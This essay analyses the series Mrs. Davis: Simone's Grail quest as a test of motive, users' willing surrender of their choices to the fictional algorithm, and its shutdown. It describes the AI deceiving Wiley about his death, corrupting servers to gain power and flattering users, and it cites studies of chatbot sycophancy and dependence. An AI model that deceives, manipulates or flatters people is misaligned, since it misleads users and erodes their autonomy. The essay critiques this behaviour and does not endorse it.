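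Mary also tells Simone that her liver won't protect her. She will survive only if she drinks out of love for Jay. If she drinks out of hatred for the algorithm, she will die as Clara did. Connolly, in *Mrs. Davis Director Frederick E.O. Toye on the Moment He Knew*, calls this "a test of motive". Connolly also notices a smaller test beforehand, when Mary holds the Grail just out of reach and Simone has to unhook her oxygen supply to get it.

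The condition is hard for Simone to meet. She started looking for the Grail so that Mrs. Davis would shut down, and she knows this will happen if she succeeds, but it can't be her reason for drinking. People who badly want something can't usually stop wanting it just because wanting it has become dangerous. The Mother Superior, who believes in Jesus and also thinks well of Mrs. Davis, reminds Simone of the good the app has done, which can weaken Simone's hatred of it but can't remove her original motive.

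If Simone destroys the Grail, Jay will be at peace, but she will never see him in person again. If she loved him mainly for the comfort of his company, she would have good reason to leave the cup alone. Drinking from it makes sense as an act of love only if she cares more about his freedom than about having him there. Mary faced the same choice when she made the Grail, and chose wrongly. Simone's willingness to lose Jay doesn't prove that she acts out of love, because someone who hated Mrs. Davis enough might accept the same loss. The story therefore uses the Grail itself to test her motive.

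Before drinking from the Grail, Simone asks the Mother Superior to take it far across the sea if the attempt fails. Looper connects this request with the nun who escapes with the Grail in the opening scene. Simone visits the restaurant one last time, where Jay finally eats a meal someone else has made, a sandwich of honey butter and beef baloney. Then she drinks and the Grail turns to dust, whereas Frodo, at the same point in his story, can't bring himself to destroy the ring.

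Simone loses both Jay's company and the proof that he exists. Gilpin told Connolly that it would make sense for Simone to turn to an AI for comfort at this point, and compared her situation to "the first day out of rehab". Gilpin thinks Simone isn't yet "a fully formed person of faith". But Owen Harris, who directed the finale, says in TVLine's *Mrs. Davis Director Breaks Down That Finale Reveal* that her faith is probably stronger because it relies less on meeting Jay. Both can be right if Simone has only just begun to practise the kind of faith the other sisters have always had.

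Lindelof told Bennett that the series wasn't going to be about a nun losing her faith, and that Hernandez "never wavered" on how to write her. The quest instead tests Simone's willingness to let Jay go.

### Can a mistake test anyone?

An obvious objection to calling the quest a test of devotion is that Simone crossed the world because software misinterpreted a slogan about customer service, and a misunderstanding can't measure anyone's devotion.

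One reply is that a test doesn't need an examiner. A long illness can test a marriage although nobody arranged it, and what it reveals depends on how the couple behave. Similarly, Simone's devotion could show in how she carried out the task, regardless of who gave it to her or why. This reply is persuasive for the last part of the quest. By the time she drinks, she has met Joy and knows how silly the origin of her mission is. She also knows what she will lose, which she didn't when she accepted the mission.

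The reply works less well for the earlier episodes. According to the season synopsis, Simone makes her deal with the algorithm "to exact her revenge", and much of her persistence could come from anger. Someone who wanted revenge badly enough would also have boarded the boat and gone into the whale. Her conduct up to then shows courage and stubbornness but can't show much about her love for Jay, because she didn't yet know the quest had anything to do with freeing him.

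Mary's part in the story weakens the objection in another way, since she wanted the Grail destroyed for a good reason and believed only Simone could do it. She is the closest thing the quest has to an examiner, but she is mostly a mother trying to undo the harm she did to her son, and she sent Simone off without explaining any of this. Hernandez described her as another mother "who felt responsible for her child's pain". Hernandez also told Connolly that mothers and daughters were a "North Star" for the series, and that the adventure was a chance to mend things between Simone and Celeste. She probably thought of the quest more as a story about mothers and their children than as a religious trial.

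Harris took a more practical lesson from the handbook. He told TVLine that people should think about how much of their time they invest in technology, because someone could devote a whole life to a quest and then discover that it was "actually dumb". Devotion doesn't make a task worth doing. Simone was lucky that her quest was worthwhile, because if the Grail had been an ordinary cup, she would have risked her life for a sentence in a restaurant handbook, even if she had loved Jay just as much.

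## Trust in the AI and the control it gains

Simone follows Mrs. Davis's instructions only to get rid of it, but most users follow theirs gladly. Hernandez told Vulture that the algorithm's "superpower" is that it doesn't turn people into sheep: "They're going to willingly surrender themselves to her influence." Unlike HAL or Skynet, a machine that people obey willingly doesn't need to use force. It is also harder to object to, because its users can say they chose it. The New Republic's *Mrs. Davis Is Weirder Than Anything AI Could Dream Up* describes the danger as users losing their autonomy, "or any desire for it".

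### How willing are the users?

The word "willingly" rules out coercion, which works by threat or force, but not persuasion or manipulation. People may feel equally willing to give up a decision whether someone persuaded them with good reasons or manipulated them by lying or playing on a weakness. So voluntarily surrendering decisions can be sensible or can result from a trick. Hernandez can hardly object to surrender as such, since she admires nuns for their vows.

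In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that it might weaken people's control over their own beliefs and choices. Because children defer to their parents and adults sometimes put themselves under another person's authority, they treat deference as harmful only when it leads to false beliefs, to value judgments that aren't really the person's own, or to actions that go against the person's values. They found a severe risk of this in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But some users called the chatbot "Master", asked its permission for everyday decisions and told it "you know better than me", so some people do surrender willingly to an AI, as Hernandez imagined.

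Suppose a user of Mrs. Davis takes meals to strangers to earn wings. The user knows about the reward, faces no threats, and can stop. If this person values helping others, the arrangement passes the test easily. The user gives up little more than the choice of whom to help, much like a volunteer on a charity's rota.

The same arrangement can also go wrong. In one scene, a man uses a giant magnifying glass to blow up a truckload of the convent's jam, which bankrupts the nuns. The New Republic points out that he wants his wings. He acts as willingly as the user with the meals, but he has either stopped asking whether the task is good or assumed that Mrs. Davis knows. The user with the meals may have stopped asking too, but nobody would notice as long as the tasks were kind.

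Wiley accepted an expiration date, the day he is meant to die, in return for wings. On that day he enters a pyramid-like building in the desert, where a handler insists he will die on a roller coaster. Den of Geek traces the ride to the Euthanasia Coaster, a hypothetical ride that Julijonas Urbonas designed in 2010, with a 1,600-foot first hill and seven loops that would starve the brain of oxygen. Wiley has always suspected that the expiration date is a bluff. He begins to doubt that it is, but he rides anyway and survives. Owen Harris, who directed the finale, told Screen Rant that the ride is "ultimately psychological".

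Mrs. Davis therefore lets Wiley believe something false about his own death, and works hard to keep him believing it. This is manipulation, although an honest version of the offer would have killed him. Vulture's essay on the finale, *Mrs. Davis Wasn’t Really About AI After All*, argues that the ride turns his "self-loathing need for algorithmic achievement" into a wish to go on living. The benefit is real, but his self-loathing casts doubt on the original bargain, because a man who dislikes himself enough to trade his life for a badge isn't in a good position to bargain. He can't easily back out later, either. A review of the seventh episode on Queer Horror Movies mentions that he has 48 hours to turn himself in, which sounds like the treatment of a fugitive.

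### Why they trust it

Mrs. Davis has a reassuring name, which Hernandez described to Lussier as "way past Siri or Alexa". Lindelof had already suggested that the AI would identify as female. They named it after a schoolteacher, whom Hernandez described to Vulture as a powerful woman who would also take a pupil aside and "whisper something really nurturing and sweet". Mrs. Davis speaks to users privately through an earbud, which is fairly close to that whisper. Other users call the algorithm Mum, Madonna or Mamá. Children obey mothers and teachers before they are old enough to judge whether they should, so these names probably encourage obedience as well as affection.

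Its answers are meant to please, too, and Gilpin called it "just a robot puppy" in her interview with Connolly.

Real chatbots also flatter their users, which researchers call sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models of the GPT-4o generation and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. Those who got support rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. They also trusted the chatbot 6 to 9% more and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher, though an intention to return after one conversation is weak evidence of dependence. Ibrahim,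 Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 people for three weeks, assigning them a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or none. By the end, people with the flattering chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they spent no less time with others. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that flattery merely irritated many ChatGPT users, and that about 1.4% of the discussion concerned addiction. Flattery seems to raise trust modestly and to make people more inclined to ask a chatbot for advice, a much weaker effect than the dependence in the series.

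Simone resists the friendly name by insisting on "it". A resistance leader shares her irritation, protesting that "Nobody calls Facebook ‘Doug’!" Joy, the programmer, agrees with them both, telling Simone in the finale that algorithms have coders rather than mothers (Collins, 2023). Los Angeles Times columnist Brian Merchant, who quotes the Facebook line, thinks the pronoun matters because people trust other people more than machines, so a program that seems human draws them in.

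The New Republic gives a more personal explanation. As a child, Simone pretended every night to be a stranger in the audience of her father's magic show, and the act ended when he came to collect her afterwards. If it had never ended, she would have remained a stranger to him, and for her a machine that everybody treats as a person is a trick that never ends.

Cheng and colleagues' experiments only partly support Merchant. The researchers showed participants the same advice but told some that it came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Participants trusted the advice more when told it came from a person, but flattery swayed both groups about equally. Calling Mrs. Davis "it" might make users a little more suspicious without protecting their judgment. Hearing the words through a proxy wouldn't help much either. Hernandez calls Mrs. Davis "she" in interviews.

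### The benevolent app and the forced card

When Hernandez wished for an app that would tell people what to do, Lindelof wondered what a "benevolent app" would look like and what it would take for him to trust it. He worried about motives, because his other apps were all selling something. Joy asks a similar question in the finale, when she pitches an app that would help people instead of harming them.

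Mrs. Davis seems well-meaning. It no longer has anything to sell, and it seems to want people to be happy. But people usually expect an adviser to be competent and honest as well, and Mrs. Davis mistakes a slogan for an instruction and deceives Wiley. Still, Simone, its fiercest opponent, can rely on it to keep its word about shutting down, and her whole plan depends on this. Joy assures her that it will shut down as promised, and it does, according to The Cinemaholic's *Mrs Davis Season 1 Finale Recap*.

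Lindelof also compared algorithms to a magician's force, a technique that makes a spectator pick the card the magician wants while feeling free to pick any of them. He asked whether people's decisions are now "generated algorithmically versus of our own free will". This complicates Hernandez's remark about willing surrender, because the spectator also picks willingly, so users who sincerely say they are free may be wrong. A more useful test is whether people could have chosen otherwise, since predicting what someone will like and recommending it isn't a force if the alternatives remain open. In the show they mostly could, because a user can ignore a quest and about half of humanity doesn't use the app.

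The comparison suits Simone and Wiley better, because both set out to oppose Mrs. Davis, which wants their opposition. The algorithm arranges to meet Simone in her elementary school and gives her a Queen of Hearts playing card as her only clue. Merchant explains that it picks "main characters" to keep its users engrossed, and that a nun who despises AI makes great content. In the seventh episode, Mrs. Davis tells Wiley that it likes the idea of a rebellion because it has gained power by corrupting his servers.

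A magician's audience knows there is a trick and has bought tickets to see it, but users of Mrs. Davis haven't agreed to anything like that. Neither have most people brought up in a religion, and Merchant notes that other institutions were steering people's decisions long before consumer technology existed.

### Turning it off

The best argument for keeping Mrs. Davis is that, according to the New Republic, it has "apparently" ended war, famine and poverty. If this is even roughly true, turning it off could kill a great many people. The Mother Superior argues more gently that people have found meaning in what the app gave them, and she sees it as working alongside Jesus. The app has also got a broken windmill going again by having users pedal an exercise bike in shifts.

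Simone's complaint against Mrs. Davis is also weaker by then. She blamed the algorithm for her father's death, but in the seventh episode she learns that he faked it, partly out of embarrassment at having teamed up with Mrs. Davis. He then died of natural causes, possibly a heart attack, while hiding in a piano at his own funeral.

Simone ends Mrs. Davis for a different reason: it can satisfy people but can't care about them. They discuss this through Simone's mother, Celeste, who relays Mrs. Davis's words. Mrs. Davis suggests that every mother's purpose is to protect her children from pain. Simone answers that nobody can avoid pain, and that a mother's job is to "help us when we experience it".

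Someone whose village no longer starves may not mind whether the algorithm cares. Vulture's essay raises this objection ("You still got the thing!") and replies that satisfaction is worth little and doesn't last, and that only caring makes the world better. That is hard to reconcile with the end of famine. A better defence of Simone is that satisfying people and caring for them lead to different actions when people want something that is bad for them, or don't want to hear something they need to know. Mrs. Davis has also tried to destroy the standard when it couldn't satisfy everybody, and a similar response to a food shortage could be dangerous.

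Even with a good reason to shut down Mrs. Davis, Simone is deciding for billions of people who chose to use it and never chose her to decide for them. Mrs. Davis agrees to the shutdown because it thinks only its harshest critic can judge it fairly, though harsh critics are often unfair. Lindelof seems comfortable with the arrangement. He told the Los Angeles Times that Simone became a way to have someone determine whether it should be on or off, "Because we need someone to do that for us." This is close to wanting an app that tells people what to do. Simone also hides the app's origin from the Mother Superior to protect her happiness, although she tells Mrs. Davis that a mother can't provide that kind of protection.

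Hernandez told Connolly that she wrote the aftermath "absent Damon". Its scenes show a car crash, an abandoned shopping cart in a parking lot, and users around the world struggling to manage. They reminded Connolly of Lindelof's *The Leftovers*, in which many people suddenly vanish, though Hernandez has never seen it. The scenes are the series' best evidence of how much control Mrs. Davis had gained. The AI's users had always been free to take out their earbuds, but by the end they could hardly function without them.

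Lindelof says losing a phone signal brings ten minutes of panic and then relief. The finale shows the panic but ends before either relief or war could follow, so viewers can't tell whether Simone was right. In the last shot, the windmill is still turning after the last cyclist has left. Harris told Connolly that the cause could be the breeze, something spiritual or something mechanical.

### Is the series a call to shut AI down?

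The Los Angeles Times headline credits both creators with "a radical idea for AI: Shut it down". The column appeared on April 20, 2023, shortly after Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and others signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development. In it, Merchant likens Simone to the Luddites, the English workers who broke machines during the Industrial Revolution. He says they objected to what particular machines were doing to their work. Simone, a magician's daughter, has a similar grievance because her family lost its living to an app.

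Most of the support for the headline comes from Lindelof, who says he hopes Simone "really turns it off". Hernandez speaks of "an anxiety that we could get to this place" and jokes that the world's best cheeseburger comes from In-N-Out. According to the column, neither of them opposes all technology, and Lindelof was open to using ChatGPT to suggest ideas in a writers' room. They also told TechCrunch that the series isn't anti-technology, which fits Hernandez's wish to have viewers ask whether technology was helping them. The headline therefore overstates her position, although the heroine does turn the machine off, which fairly strongly suggests that the series' answer is no.

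Hernandez told TechCrunch that algorithms can be "super dumb and silly", and that people enjoy this stupidity because "it makes us feel a little better about our position in society". That comfort doesn't last in the series, where a silly algorithm runs half the world. It gained control by being pleasant and always available, without needing to be clever. Her remarks help explain her anxiety, which makes most sense as a worry about how readily people would hand over their decisions.

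This also partly answers the New Republic, which loved the series but called Mrs. Davis "not a particularly new vision of AI" and said that its benefits come from the clichés of tech-optimists and its risks from those of tech-pessimists. That criticism fits the algorithm of the early episodes, which seems to know everything and threatens people's autonomy, better than the one in the finale, because both camps usually imagine a machine that is brilliant at what it does. The criticism still has some force, since an AI that takes a badly worded goal too literally is an old worry too. Hernandez's less familiar idea is that people might give control to a foolish machine because it reminds them of a favourite teacher, and that it might agree to be turned off when somebody finally asks.
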